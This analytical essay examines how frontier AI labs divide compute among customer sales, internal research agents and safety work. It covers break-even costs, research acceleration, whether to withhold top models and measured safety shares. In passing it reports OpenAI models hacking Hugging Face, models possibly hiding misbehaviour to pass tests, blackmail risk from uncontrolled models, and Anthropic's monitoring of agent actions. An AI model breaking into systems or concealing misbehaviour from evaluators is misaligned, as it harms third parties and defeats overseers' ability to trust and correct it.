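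These figures leave out the agents' experiments and any strategic value in being ahead of rivals. The 10% is also a guess. If the new model raised revenue by only 5%, the break-even acceleration would be 1.56. Anthropic describes its research as significantly faster, but not twice as fast, so the actual acceleration could be above or below these thresholds.

### Saved staff time

By mid-August 2026, the median person in OpenAI's research organisation was using more than $600 of agent inference a day at API prices, and the person at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000. Willison (2026) notes that the median was close to zero in February and about $150 in June. It rose steeply from late July, when he guesses staff gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra.

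An engineer who costs $500,000 a year, as in the earlier example, costs $2,000 per working day, assuming about 250 working days a year. The median researcher's agents pay for themselves if they save about 30% of a day's work. Agents that use $7,000 of inference a day have to do the work of three and a half engineers to break even. API prices overstate the lost sales, so the true thresholds are probably lower.

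Spending rose faster than any published measure of what the agents achieved. OpenAI's data on success rates run only to July, before most of the increase in spending. Researchers may have found much more valuable uses for their agents in August. Or they may have given a better model less valuable work, since using it cost them nothing personally.

OpenAI also reports that its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in mid-August, and that before June agents' total running time had been less than the total hours people worked. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the ratio shows how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they can replace. It doesn't mean that agents did three quarters of the research, because an agent's workday may include hours spent waiting for a job to finish or working on something that fails.

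Some of the clearest savings are in support work. Several OpenAI teams that held office hours to help researchers fix their experiments noticed attendance falling in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Fewer people now ask for help in one of the company's main technical support channels, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that has taken over the questions. Staff who used to answer them can do other work.

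Other savings are harder to count. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of API errors at Anthropic by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. At $500,000 a year, that would be $2 million of labour, but Anthropic says this kind of work wouldn't have happened without Claude. The benefit is therefore what the company gained from having fewer errors, not the four years of salary.

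Agents can be cheap even when the cost of their experiments is included. In a safety research project at Anthropic, agents worked for 800 cumulative hours and used about $18,000 of compute, or $22.50 an hour. At $2,000 a day, an engineer costs $250 an hour. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models. Comparing hourly rates also assumes an agent's hour is worth as much as an engineer's, which nobody has shown.

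If agents were replacing staff on a large scale, salaries would make up a shrinking share of research spending. Chan and colleagues propose tracking this through the capital share, the part of research spending that goes to compute and other capital. At Anthropic, spending on training, research and internal use grew about fivefold in a year, while headcount grew less than threefold. The capital share probably rose, but bigger training runs would have raised it even without agents.

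### Why the gains don't yet sustain themselves

Faster research produces better models, which could speed up the research that produces the next ones. Cunningham and colleagues ask when such a loop would be strong enough for progress in AI capabilities to keep accelerating even if a developer added no more staff or compute. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. In their model, it happens when the product of three numbers is greater than one:

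return to research × effect of capabilities on research effort × effect of algorithmic efficiency on capabilities > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Efficiency and effort have each roughly tripled every year, so Cunningham and colleagues set the return to 1.

The Epoch Capabilities Index measures AI capabilities by combining results from many benchmarks into one score. One estimate, based on past models, is that a 1% rise in algorithmic efficiency adds about 0.065 points to the index.

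The remaining number is the percentage by which one more point on the index raises research effort. There is almost no direct evidence for it, so the paper calculates how large it would have to be for the acceleration to sustain itself, which is about 15%. A 15% rise in research effort raises algorithmic efficiency by about 15% too, which adds 15 × 0.065, or roughly one more point, to the index. That point raises research effort by another 15%, and so on. Below 15%, each round adds less than the one before, and the acceleration dies out.

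For scale, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7. Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues then estimate the actual figure from Anthropic's survey. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no conclusive evidence that AI sped up engineering at all. A fourfold rise in research productivity over those 16 points, as the survey suggests, would be about 9% per point, but they think fourfold is very likely an overestimate. A gain of less than twofold, in line with the August Risk Report, would be about 4% per point or less.

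Two of the authors call this calibration "very loose" in a note for METR (2026), and changing one input shows why. They assume that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, but another estimate in the same paper, by Ho, is that the whole process of building a model improves tenfold a year. Using that estimate lowers the threshold from 15% to about 7% per point. The 9% implied by the staff survey would then be above the threshold, but the 4% implied by a twofold gain would still be below it.

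The average over 16 points may also hide a recent increase. A twofold gain that came entirely in the last four points would be about 17% per point, above the original threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is rising and, according to the METR note, can't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

Their paper also estimates the effect from the share of research spending that goes to agents' inference. The increase in research effort per point is that share multiplied by a number between 0.15 and 0.3, which represents how much a better model adds compared with running more copies. If agents take 5% of the research budget, the increase is only about 1%. To reach 15%, they would have to take at least half. The wide gap between 1% and 9% could mean that staff greatly overestimate how much AI helps them, or that developers had been spending much less on agents than they should,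 in which case OpenAI's 100-fold increase looks like a correction. The multiplier may also be wrong, since it comes from two older studies of different tasks.

Even a self-sustaining acceleration in research might not bring in customers. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful in the rest of the economy. Agents could improve quickly at tasks with easily checked answers, such as optimising code, but more slowly at the messier work that many businesses pay for. A developer's research would then speed up without a matching rise in what it could charge, and the sales its agents displaced would be harder to recover.

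Sales can speed up research too. In a fuller version of the model, better AI models bring in revenue, which pays for more chips for training, experiments and agents. Giving up sales to run agents weakens this loop. For now the effect is small, because investors finance most of what AI developers spend. Anthropic has enough cash to lose a billion dollars of sales and still buy almost as many chips next year. A developer that pays for its chips out of sales would lose the revenue and also run fewer experiments the next year.

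## Whether to sell the strongest model at all

A developer that runs its own agents on some of its accelerators can still use the rest to sell access to its best model. It could go further and stop selling that model, offering customers a weaker one or products built with the best one. Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell* set out the commercial case for this in July 2026. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, rejected the idea in an interview the same week. He said "I want to put that in everyone's hands" and called concentrated power over AI "a terrifying thing".

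The argument for keeping the model needs four premises:

1. The model is worth more to its developer than to any buyer.
2. The developer can turn that value into money.
3. The lead lasts long enough to repay the lost sales.
4. Investors will fund the wait.

A developer can use a model internally while also selling it, so faster research isn't in itself a reason to withhold it. Withholding the model adds exclusivity by denying it to customers and rivals. That makes sense only if the exclusivity is worth more than the lost sales.

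### What exclusivity is worth

Some advantages shrink when more people have them. Suppose a model finds a price gap between two markets and its developer earns $1 million a month by trading on it. If the developer sells the model to a second trader, their competition halves the gap, and each earns $250,000 a month. The second trader would pay at most $250,000 a month for access, so the developer's monthly income would fall from $1 million to at most $500,000.

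A rival that buys the best model can use it in AI research to improve its own, so each sale to a rival can narrow the seller's lead.

Most customers, however, don't compete with each other for the same profits. A hospital that drafts letters with Claude doesn't make it less useful to a law firm that reviews contracts with it. To earn the hospital's revenue itself, an AI developer would need patients, records and licences that it lacks. Any business the developer ran in-house would have to earn more from its compute, after staff and other costs, than the next customer would pay for that compute. A trading desk might manage that, but it would soon run out of price gaps to exploit and would probably need only a small part of the fleet.

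A developer with a few such uses could also refuse to sell to trading firms or rival labs and keep selling to everyone else. Such a ban would be hard to enforce. In a passage quoted by Stratechery, Anthropic says that three Chinese labs, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude.

### Turning a lead into products

In Big Technology's account, the right strategy depends on the size of a developer's lead. One or two developers far ahead of the rest should sell their models at a high markup. Several developers that are nearly tied should sell products built on their models, because competition pushes down the price of tokens. A developer with a narrow lead, as OpenAI and Anthropic had in July, may do best to withhold its strongest model and build products that competitors can't yet match.

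The argument against selling the strongest model is that competition among perhaps five to seven frontier labs shifts profits from the models to the companies with the best products and the owners of the compute that runs them. If the labs will end up competing on products anyway, a lab that sells its best model is equipping its future competitors. Established software companies also look vulnerable because they have old products, rigid organisations and a "capability overhang", meaning they use much less of AI's capability than they could. Anthropic has already moved into products with Claude Code and Claude Design, and OpenAI has put its coding agent inside the ChatGPT app.

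Anthropic built Claude Code into a large business while selling the underlying models to other companies, so a lab can compete on products without withholding its models. Exclusivity is also hard to keep once a product runs on a withheld model, because a rival can open an account and train on the model's output. The developer can keep the model hidden only by using it to write software that runs without it.

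Withholding the strongest model would also drive away customers who build on the developer's models. They would be competing against their own supplier with a weaker model than it uses, and could move to another lab. Big Technology itself expects that hoarding would "likely demolish" API revenue.

Customers also give a developer information about its model. When programmers accept some of the model's edits and reject others, the developer learns where the model fails, and it can train on that record if its terms allow. A developer that withholds its best model learns about that model only from its own staff and agents, who mostly do AI research and engineering. A rival that sells to banks and hospitals would learn much more about the work those customers pay for.

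### How long a lead lasts

The longer a company withholds a model, the more sales it loses. Axadle's *Anthropic Warns AI May Pose Existential Risks to Humanity in IPO Filing* reports that Anthropic told investors new models drive demand and therefore revenue. Anthropic's recent growth fits that claim. At the end of September, its adjusted revenue was running at about $71 billion a year. By the end of October, the first full month with Opus 5.5 on sale, the rate was about $81 billion, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Nvidia, Microsoft i Google stawiają na Anthropica. Nadchodzi gigantyczny debiut na giełdzie*.

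If the whole $10 billion increase came from Opus 5.5, withholding that model would have cost Anthropic about $0.8 billion a month. New computing capacity and a recovery from a slow summer probably explain some of the increase, so the cost may be lower. It could also be higher, because customers who leave for a better model may not come back.

Competition limits how long a developer could hold back its strongest model. Freely downloadable models trail the best closed ones by about four months, according to an Epoch AI estimate cited in Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. If a developer stopped releasing better models, free ones would therefore match what it sells in about four months. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro already costs half as much as Opus 5.5.

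In August, open models processed more than half of the text traffic on Vercel, a platform for software developers, up from 13% in April, but Anthropic still received nearly two thirds of the spending. Customers apparently use cheap models for bulk work and pay Anthropic for what those models can't do well. This suggests that a developer that withheld its best model would give up the sales where it faces the least competition.

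Withholding the model for four months would cost about $3.3 billion at the October rate. To recover that over the following two years, an exclusive product would have to earn about $140 million a month more than it would if rivals had the same model. A large software business could do that if its customers found it hard to switch. But other closed labs are closer behind than the open ones, and Yeni Şafak notes that none of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google has kept its lead for long, so the head start might last only weeks.

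### What leaks out anyway

Rivals can learn how a model works even if they can't buy it. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that researchers gossip, change jobs and reconstruct methods from public information. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Several labs built reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, within months of OpenAI's first one.

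Part of the effect is that other labs learn something is possible, which gives them the confidence to spend money on it. Keeping the model private would delay that, because nobody outside would see the result, but it wouldn't stop a researcher from taking the idea to a new employer.

Withholding the strongest model does more to prevent distillation, in which a developer trains its model on a stronger model's outputs. Distillation can take little data. Researchers distilled DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, with about 4 billion tokens, while MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. Smaller copies are less capable. On GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, DeepSeek-R1 answered 71.5% correctly. A distilled model that used nearly as many weights per token answered 62.1% correctly, and one about 25 times smaller answered 33.8%.

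Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation makes up for part, but not all, of a tenfold disadvantage in compute. Cutting off access would therefore hurt the labs with the least compute. It would do little against OpenAI or Google, which have the resources to train their own frontier models and are the rivals most likely to overtake Anthropic in any four-month period.

Stratechery argues that the leading labs would also pay less for compute if open models were weaker. Companies that can run a good open model on rented chips compete with the labs for those chips, and would have less use for them if the model were worse. The labs would save more during a chip shortage.

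### When faster research would change the answer

A developer's research lead could grow if its best model speeds up work on the next one. Epoch AI wrote in April 2026 that this advantage was perhaps noticeable but not "game-changing", and that it would probably become game-changing within a few years.

For a rough estimate of the threshold, suppose rivals' own models make their research 1.3 times as fast as it would be without AI. Rivals would match the developer's speed if they could buy its best model, so withholding it preserves the difference. In four months, a developer working 1.5 times as fast does work that would take six months without AI, while its rivals do 5.2 months' worth, so the lead grows by 0.8 months. The last column values each month of lead at $0.83 billion, the estimated monthly sales from Opus 5.5.

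| Developer's research speed (rivals at 1.3) | Lead gained in four months | Value of the lead |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 0.8 months | $0.7 billion |
| 2 times | 2.8 months | $2.3 billion |
| 2.3 times | 4 months | $3.3 billion |
| 3 times | 6.8 months | $5.7 billion |

Withholding the strongest model breaks even when AI makes the developer's research 2.3 times as fast. Anthropic said in August that it did not believe AI had doubled the pace of its research, which puts it below the threshold. The calculation also overstates the benefit of withholding, because it assumes that rivals would match the developer's speed if the model were sold. Rivals might instead lack the compute to run enough agents, or prefer their own models.

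The case for withholding the strongest model depends more on a developer's research speed relative to its rivals' than on its absolute speed. If nearly tied labs have nearly equal models, their research probably speeds up by similar amounts, and a developer gains little by withholding its own model. The case would be much stronger if one lab's agents began improving their successors quickly while other labs' agents did not. A few months' lead could then keep growing, and the lost sales would soon look small.

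### Who would fund the wait

Anthropic could easily afford to withhold one model for a few months. A loss of $3.3 billion is about 2.5% of the cash and short-term investments it held at the end of September, based on CNN Chile's figures. Withholding every new model for years would be harder to afford, because Anthropic needs rapidly growing revenue to pay for its compute contracts.

Investors might react long before the money ran out. *Anthropic opens books on AI's explosive growth and staggering costs* (Saini and Wang, 2026) reports that when Anthropic disclosed some of its finances at an investor event in October, some current and prospective investors cut their valuation of the company from roughly $2 trillion to about $1.5 trillion within a week. That fall is about 150 times the estimated cost of withholding Opus 5.5. Markets were also falling that month, so disappointing growth may explain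 only part of it. Still, a company that deliberately gave up sales could lose far more in valuation than in revenue.

Some of Anthropic's investors would lose in other ways. Google and Amazon own shares, supply compute and resell Claude, so if Anthropic kept its strongest model to itself, they would have a weaker product to resell. Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and TSMC joined Google and Microsoft in agreeing to buy $26 billion of shares alongside the public offering. These chip makers have less reason to object, because they sell the same hardware whether Anthropic uses it for customers or for agents.

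Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors have to balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people the company affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. This makes it easier to defend withholding a dangerous model, but it would help less if they withheld a safe one to build a lucrative trading business.

### What Anthropic told investors

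Passages from Anthropic's prospectus quoted in the news support much of thezvi's reading that the company expects to lose to its rivals unless Claude improves its own successors. According to Axadle, Anthropic calls a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of model launches "inherent to remaining at the frontier". Yeni Şafak quotes a warning that Anthropic's safety measures "could slow our capability gains" relative to competitors without similar limits. Both passages make speed a condition of staying competitive, and automated research is a way to go faster. But the claim that Anthropic's business will fail without automated research appears in neither passage and rests on thezvi's reading.

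Anthropic also describes its reliance on AI-built models as a danger. Models could pass flaws that are "difficult to detect or remediate" to their successors, which could arrive too quickly for the company to evaluate and safeguard, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

The plan gives Anthropic a strong reason to run agents but not to hoard models. Agents help it finish the next model sooner, and revenue from selling that model pays for compute for the next round. If Anthropic withheld its models, it would lose that revenue. Investors who accept the plan should expect Anthropic to use a lot of compute internally and to release models often.

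### Restricted and delayed models

Developers already withhold some models from most customers for safety reasons. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it said the model had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave a limited group of companies access so that they could fix flaws before attackers found them.

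Stratechery supports using the model this way but points out that the restriction also suited Anthropic commercially. The company was short of compute, and flat-rate subscribers would have used a lot of it without paying more. The limited release also made distillation harder and protected Anthropic's prices. Outsiders couldn't tell how much each motive mattered.

Later releases give some evidence that, at least by November, Anthropic was restricting Mythos mainly for safety. That month it launched Fable 5.2 and its restricted variant, Mythos 5.2, on the same day, so it can earn revenue from most of the underlying model's abilities while restricting the dangerous ones. A company hoarding the model for commercial advantage would not have put Fable on sale.

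If a developer keeps its strongest model for internal use, running agents on it becomes cheaper, because each hour of agent work displaces sales of a less valuable model. Suppose an accelerator-hour earns $15 when the developer sells its best model and $12 when it sells the next best. An accelerator-hour of agent work then costs $15 in lost sales if the best model is on sale and $12 if it isn't. A developer that adds agents until the last hour is worth only as much as the sales it displaces would therefore run more of them after restricting the model. If customers left for a rival because the weaker model disappointed them, some chips would be idle, and running agents on those chips would cost almost nothing.

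The restriction still costs the developer money overall. A developer that serves customers for 1,000 hours a day loses $3,000 a day in sales, while the opportunity cost of 200 hours of agent work falls by only $600. But because that opportunity cost does fall, a safety restriction can move compute towards internal research without anyone deciding that research has become more valuable.

Delaying a release has the same effect. Anthropic's staff were already using Mythos Preview in March, before the company announced it. Saini and Wang report that Dario Amodei has called for the industry to slow the release of new capabilities. If developers slow their releases but not their research, each model will spend longer being used only by its developer.

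Safety concerns can also restrict internal use. In August, they led OpenAI to tighten security for Astra, which shifted reinforcement learning compute to other models. A developer that was as cautious about internal use as about external use would run fewer agents on its most dangerous model.

### Power and outside scrutiny

Anthropic describes its technology as offering "potentially decisive influence over a broad range of human undertakings", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic’s IPO pitch embraces AI’s promise and peril*. If it kept its strongest models to itself, the few people who direct its agents would hold that influence. Altman described this danger, though he also has a commercial reason to do so, since OpenAI earns money by selling access.

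Selling a model spreads its benefits only partly, because the developer still sets the price and terms and can give its own teams more compute than any customer could buy. Selling it also spreads its dangerous abilities. Restricting a model that can break into most computers may reduce harm from criminals while giving its developer an advantage nobody else has.

Withholding a model also limits what outsiders can learn about it. Anthropic told investors that models can develop abilities in training that go unnoticed until after deployment, when a serious incident sometimes reveals them. Millions of users would run into more of those abilities than a few thousand employees would. Some of those discoveries would do harm, so a developer has good reason to begin with a small group. But if it withheld the model for a long time, independent researchers would have to judge the state of AI from weaker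 systems.

Anthropic has pledged to publish more about how it uses its models to develop new ones. It will also let outside evaluators work inside the company, though thezvi notes that it won't slow its development unless the rest of the industry does too. The evaluators could test a model before anyone can buy it, but academics and customers couldn't repeat those tests until the model went on sale.

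## How much of the internal compute goes to safety

By its own count, Anthropic used about 6% of its research compute for safety work in one week of July 2026. That figure depends heavily on what the company counted as safety, because work that makes a model less dangerous often makes it more useful too.

### What counts as safety compute

Safety compute is compute used for work that aims to make models less likely to cause harm and does little to advance their capabilities. Much of it goes to alignment research, which aims to make models pursue the goals their developers intend, and to interpretability research, which aims to explain a model's answers from the activity inside it. Safety compute also includes evaluations that test for dangerous abilities.

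The condition about capability stops a developer from relabelling its ordinary research. Dean and Larsen apply it strictly, classing compute as capability work if it has any positive effect on capability, even if it also improves safety. They concede that the line is hard to draw but think its exact position matters little, as long as a developer can't get large capability gains from compute it has labelled as something else. Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that Anthropic counted work as capability research if it advanced safety and capability equally. A project that mostly improved safety and slightly improved capability presumably counted as safety.

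Interpretability research can be hard to classify as safety or capability work. Suppose a team uses 1,000 accelerator-hours to look for signs of deception inside a model and happens to find a flaw in the training data. Fixing the flaw cuts 1% from the next pre-training run, which would otherwise take a million hours. That saves 10,000 hours, ten times what the project used. The project was intended as safety research but produced a large capability gain. The developer has to log the hours before it knows the result, so it can only classify them by purpose. An auditor could reclassify such projects later, but should probably do so only when the capability gain was predictable. Otherwise, safety teams would have a reason to keep quiet about what they find.

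Reinforcement learning that makes a model more obedient is harder to classify because customers pay for obedience. A useful test is whether the developer would have run the training anyway to please customers. If so, the compute belongs to capability research. If the developer then adds 5% more training attempts to teach the model to refuse help with biological weapons, and loses some legitimate biologists as customers, that 5% is safety compute.

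Safeguard classifiers, which check customers' requests for misuse, reduce harm. But it makes more sense to count them as part of serving customers than as safety compute, because otherwise a developer could raise its safety share just by selling more inference. Dean and Larsen list them separately. In their hypothetical disclosure, classifiers take 4% of all compute and research with minimal effect on capability takes another 4%, so combining the two would double the apparent safety share without any extra research.

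Monitoring a developer's own agents is part of the cost of running them. At Anthropic, software checks every action by research and engineering agents before the action goes ahead. In August 2026 it blocked over 21,000 of more than a billion decisions, or about one in 47,000. Another system reviews the records later, and about 50 high-priority cases a week reach human reviewers, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. Anthropic needs this monitoring because it runs the agents, and most of their compute goes to capability research. If the monitors used 5% as much inference as the agents, they would add about $95 million a year to the estimated $1.9 billion of sales that 30,000 agents displace.

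### Anthropic's 6%

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, reports that 12% of the research compute that AI agents directed went to safety. According to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026), the figure covers 13 to 20 July and counts work such as alignment, interpretability and evaluations. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* describes the 6% to 12% as going to "safety monitoring", but Anthropic's examples are research topics.

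Anthropic calls both figures conservative because of how it treated work that served both purposes equally. It also warns that compute is an imperfect measure, since some safety research relies more on human expertise. That is a fair point about effort, but the same caveat would apply to a lab that was neglecting safety.

If the 6% held throughout the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent about $0.36 billion on safety compute, out of at least $5.93 billion for training, research and internal use. That is about 4% of its total compute bill, or 15% of what it spent on serving paying customers. Gan (2026) assumes a similar starting point, 5% of all compute, in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, an economic model of how a lab should divide its chips.

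A single week is a weak basis for a half-year estimate. If a large pre-training run began the following week and used as much compute as all other research combined, the safety share would fall to 3% even though safety teams had the same amount of compute. A developer could also pick a week when the safety share was unusually high. Anthropic says it will publish these measures regularly and that the outside evaluators it plans to embed will monitor them, which would help with both problems.

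Anthropic hasn't published the share of research compute that agents directed, but the two percentages imply that it was at most about half that week. If it were more than half, the agents' 12% alone would push the overall safety share above 6%, even if people's own projects included no safety work. If people gave 4% of their own compute to safety, agents would have directed a quarter of the research compute.

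Agents may do proportionately more safety work because they are not yet trusted with some capability work. People probably still direct the largest training runs, which are almost entirely capability work and make up much of the total. The 12% may therefore be due more to the kinds of project agents are given than to any decision to favour safety.

### The 20% pledge and the call for a third

In 2023 OpenAI pledged to use 20% of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, to align superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. It set up a team called Superalignment for this and disbanded it less than a year later. About half a dozen people familiar with the team told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI never kept the promise, that its leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for GPUs, and that the team's compute never came close to 20%. Jan Leike, who led the team with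 Ilya Sutskever, wrote on resigning that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (quoted in a later Fortune article, 2024).

Tech Brew cites a New Yorker report that the team got only 1% to 2% of compute, on OpenAI's oldest hardware. OpenAI has since said the pledge was for safety research in general, not for that team.

The promise was also vague. According to Quartz, one person said OpenAI had never made clear whether it meant 20% in each of the four years or 5% in each. That is a fourfold difference, but growth in OpenAI's compute matters even more, because OpenAI promised a share of the compute it had secured at one date. In the table, its total compute is assumed to triple every year after that.

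| Year of the pledge | OpenAI's compute (first year = 100) | Safety share if the pledge meant 20 units a year | Safety share if it meant 5 units a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20% | 5% |
| 2 | 300 | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| 3 | 900 | 2.2% | 0.6% |
| 4 | 2,700 | 0.7% | 0.2% |

Over the four years, the pledge would come to 2% of all the compute on the generous reading and 0.5% on the other. It would be larger if "secured" included chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received. The reported 1% to 2% falls short of either reading in the first year, and the gap is wider if the old chips count only for the work they could do. By the fourth year, OpenAI could have kept its promise in full while giving safety a much smaller share than Anthropic reports now.

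Bengio and colleagues (2024), whom Gan cites, want at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. A budget includes salaries, so Anthropic's 6% of compute isn't directly comparable. Suppose compute takes 80% of a research budget and staff take 20%, and safety gets 6% of the compute and a quarter of the staff. Safety then gets just under 10% of the budget. To reach a third with the same staff, it would need about 35% of the compute.

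Anthropic's one-week figure appears to be the only measured share from a frontier lab in 2026, and the only one that Gan, writing in November, uses to set the model's starting point. For other labs there are only proxies. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) uses publications as a proxy. It collects the titles and dates of each lab's research, has a Gemini model estimate the probability that each item is about safety, and fits a curve over time for each company.

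A lab's publications are a poor guide to how it divides its compute. Labs have strong commercial reasons to keep their training methods secret and fewer reasons to hide safety work, so safety's share of publications probably overstates its share of all research. In a tally of publications, an evaluation that used a hundred accelerator-hours also counts as much as an experiment that used a million. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* cautions against comparing Google DeepMind directly with OpenAI and Anthropic, because adding a paper to an index is different from putting a post on a company's front page.

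### Why safety gets less than it is worth

An accelerator-hour that could have served customers costs a developer the same whether it goes to a safety experiment or a capability experiment. But much of the benefit of safety research goes to people outside the company, so a developer that weighs only its own gains and losses will do too little of it.

Suppose an AI company could lower the chance of a disaster by one in a thousand by doubling its safety compute for six months, and the disaster would do $10 trillion of damage. The expected benefit to everyone is $10 billion. Shareholders can't lose more than the company is worth, so if it is worth $1.5 trillion, as some investors valued Anthropic in October, their expected gain is at most $1.5 billion.

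At Anthropic's scale in the first half of 2026, doubling safety compute would take another $0.36 billion of compute. Serving customers brings in an average of $6.8 of revenue per dollar spent, so taking that compute from them would lose the company $2.4 billion of sales. The company would refuse to do this, although the public would want it to unless customers lost more than $7.6 billion of value beyond the price they would have paid. If the company could rent replacement chips at twice the contract price, the cost would be only $0.7 billion, and even its shareholders would come out ahead. A shortage of chips therefore makes the conflict between private and public interests much worse.

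Other uses of compute also benefit people outside the company. Customers often gain more from a model than they pay for it, and rivals learn from one another's capability research. The argument that safety is underfunded therefore depends on a further claim, either that a larger share of the benefits of safety work goes to outsiders, or that capability research harms them by bringing dangerous abilities sooner. Both seem likely. A developer can charge for a better model but not for preventing a disaster.

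Competition adds to the problem. Gan cites a series of models, beginning with Armstrong and colleagues (2016), of why developers in an AI race may neglect safety. When a lab moves compute from capability to safety, only that lab loses speed, while its rivals share in the lower risk and may overtake it.

Anthropic accepts some of this logic. thezvi reads its prospectus as playing down both the danger and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. After the White House accord on AI, Anthropic commented that "you can't do safety from second place". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, later agreed that the company could have handled the remark better. He argues that a company at the frontier can raise standards for the whole industry by showing that responsible development is possible. This may well be true, but any lab can use the same argument to justify putting capability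 first, however large the risk becomes.

Safety is also harder to measure than capability. Chan and colleagues point out that a model may hide its misbehaviour, which makes it difficult to tell whether safety is improving. A capability team can ask for more chips by showing a higher benchmark score, but a safety team with better test results has to rule out that the model has only learned to pass the tests.

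### The commercial value of safety

Some of the benefit of safety work returns to the developer, because unsafe models cost money. OpenAI paused some training after it found that its models had hacked the startup Hugging Face. Fortune reported in August 2026 that the pause had lasted two weeks. Anthropic also paused some training in 2026 after incidents, and OpenAI shelved a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

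Anthropic's sales suggest that Opus 5.5 was worth up to $0.8 billion a month in extra sales, which the company would have lost by shelving the model. Doubling Anthropic's safety compute for a year would cost about $0.7 billion at contract prices, or $1.4 billion if the company had to rent at twice that price. At the higher price, the extra compute would pay for itself if it prevented just under two months of delay to a model like Opus 5.5. If Anthropic had to divert the compute from serving customers, it would lose $4.8 billion at its average revenue, and the extra compute would have to prevent nearly six months of delay.

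More safety compute might not have prevented these incidents, though. A model breaking into another company's systems shows weak security as well as poor alignment, and isolating models more tightly requires more engineering work rather than more accelerators.

The pauses probably cost less than the idle training runs suggest, because the chips could be used for other work. When OpenAI moved Astra into more secure research environments in August, other models took up about 85% of the reinforcement learning compute that Astra-class models lost. This is the best public evidence of where the compute freed by the pauses went, and it suggests that more went to other training than to customers or safety teams. The figure covers only the work that OpenAI analysed, and the remaining 15% could have gone to any of these uses.

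A developer could decide in advance that compute from a paused run goes to safety. The opportunity cost would then be the value of the next training job, which is probably lower than the value of the paused run. The safety team would also get more chips when the company most needed to know what had gone wrong.

The threat of lawsuits makes the developer bear more of the cost of harm to others. Anthropic's draft prospectus listed uncertainty about whether it could protect itself from liability for harm caused by its models, ranging from cyberattacks to possible blackmail by uncontrolled models, according to a Wall Street Journal article quoted by thezvi. Shareholders have a reason to pay for research that lowers such liabilities, but only for liabilities up to the value of the company.

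Safety may often cost an AI company more than it earns. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), from the thezvi newsletter, reproduces a reply by Amodei to Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic. Amodei listed safety steps that he said had been commercially costly in the past year, including strict biological safeguards, a delay to Mythos and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz agrees that the costs were substantial, though he thinks other considerations left Anthropic little choice in several cases. But these steps mostly reduced sales, and a company can give up many sales without giving its safety researchers more chips.

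Commercial pressure also favours some kinds of safety over others. Customers and investors notice a security breach or a delayed launch, so developers have good reason to prevent them. They have much less reason to study how to control systems that don't exist yet, which was the job of OpenAI's disbanded team. The benefits of that work may take years to arrive, and a rival may gain as much as the lab that funded it.

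### What an extra hour of safety research returns

Safety starts from a small base, so a little extra compute could make a large difference. Gan's model assumes that half of a lab's safety learning needs no dedicated compute, because the lab learns from studying the models it has already deployed. The other half rises with the square root of safety compute. If s is the safety share of all compute and the starting share is 5%, the speed of learning relative to the start is:

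½ + ½√(s / 5%)

In the model, moving one percentage point of compute into safety, from 5% to 6%, speeds up learning by about 4.8%. Adding a point to capability research, which starts at 50%, speeds it up by only about 1%. Doubling safety's share to 10% speeds up learning by only about a fifth, because returns fall quickly. These numbers are assumptions, and a lab with few good ideas for safety experiments would gain less.

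Agents could raise the return on safety compute by supplying more ideas and labour. Anthropic tested this in an $18,000 safety project published in April 2026. Nine Claude agents worked in parallel on an open-ended problem, each proposing hypotheses, running experiments and sharing findings through a common forum. Two human researchers worked on the same problem for a week. The Next Web reports how much of a performance gap each group recovered. The table assumes each person worked 40 hours at $250 an hour, the rate used earlier.

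| | Nine agents | Two researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Hours worked | 800 | 80 |
| Cost | $18,000 of compute | $20,000 of pay, plus any compute |
| Performance gap recovered | 97% | 23% |
| Percentage points per hour | 0.12 | 0.29 |
| Percentage points per $1,000 | 5.4 | 1.15 at most |

An hour of a person's work achieved more than twice as much as an hour of an agent's, but it cost about 11 times as much. Per dollar, the agents achieved nearly five times as much. The agents could also have finished in under four days by working around the clock.

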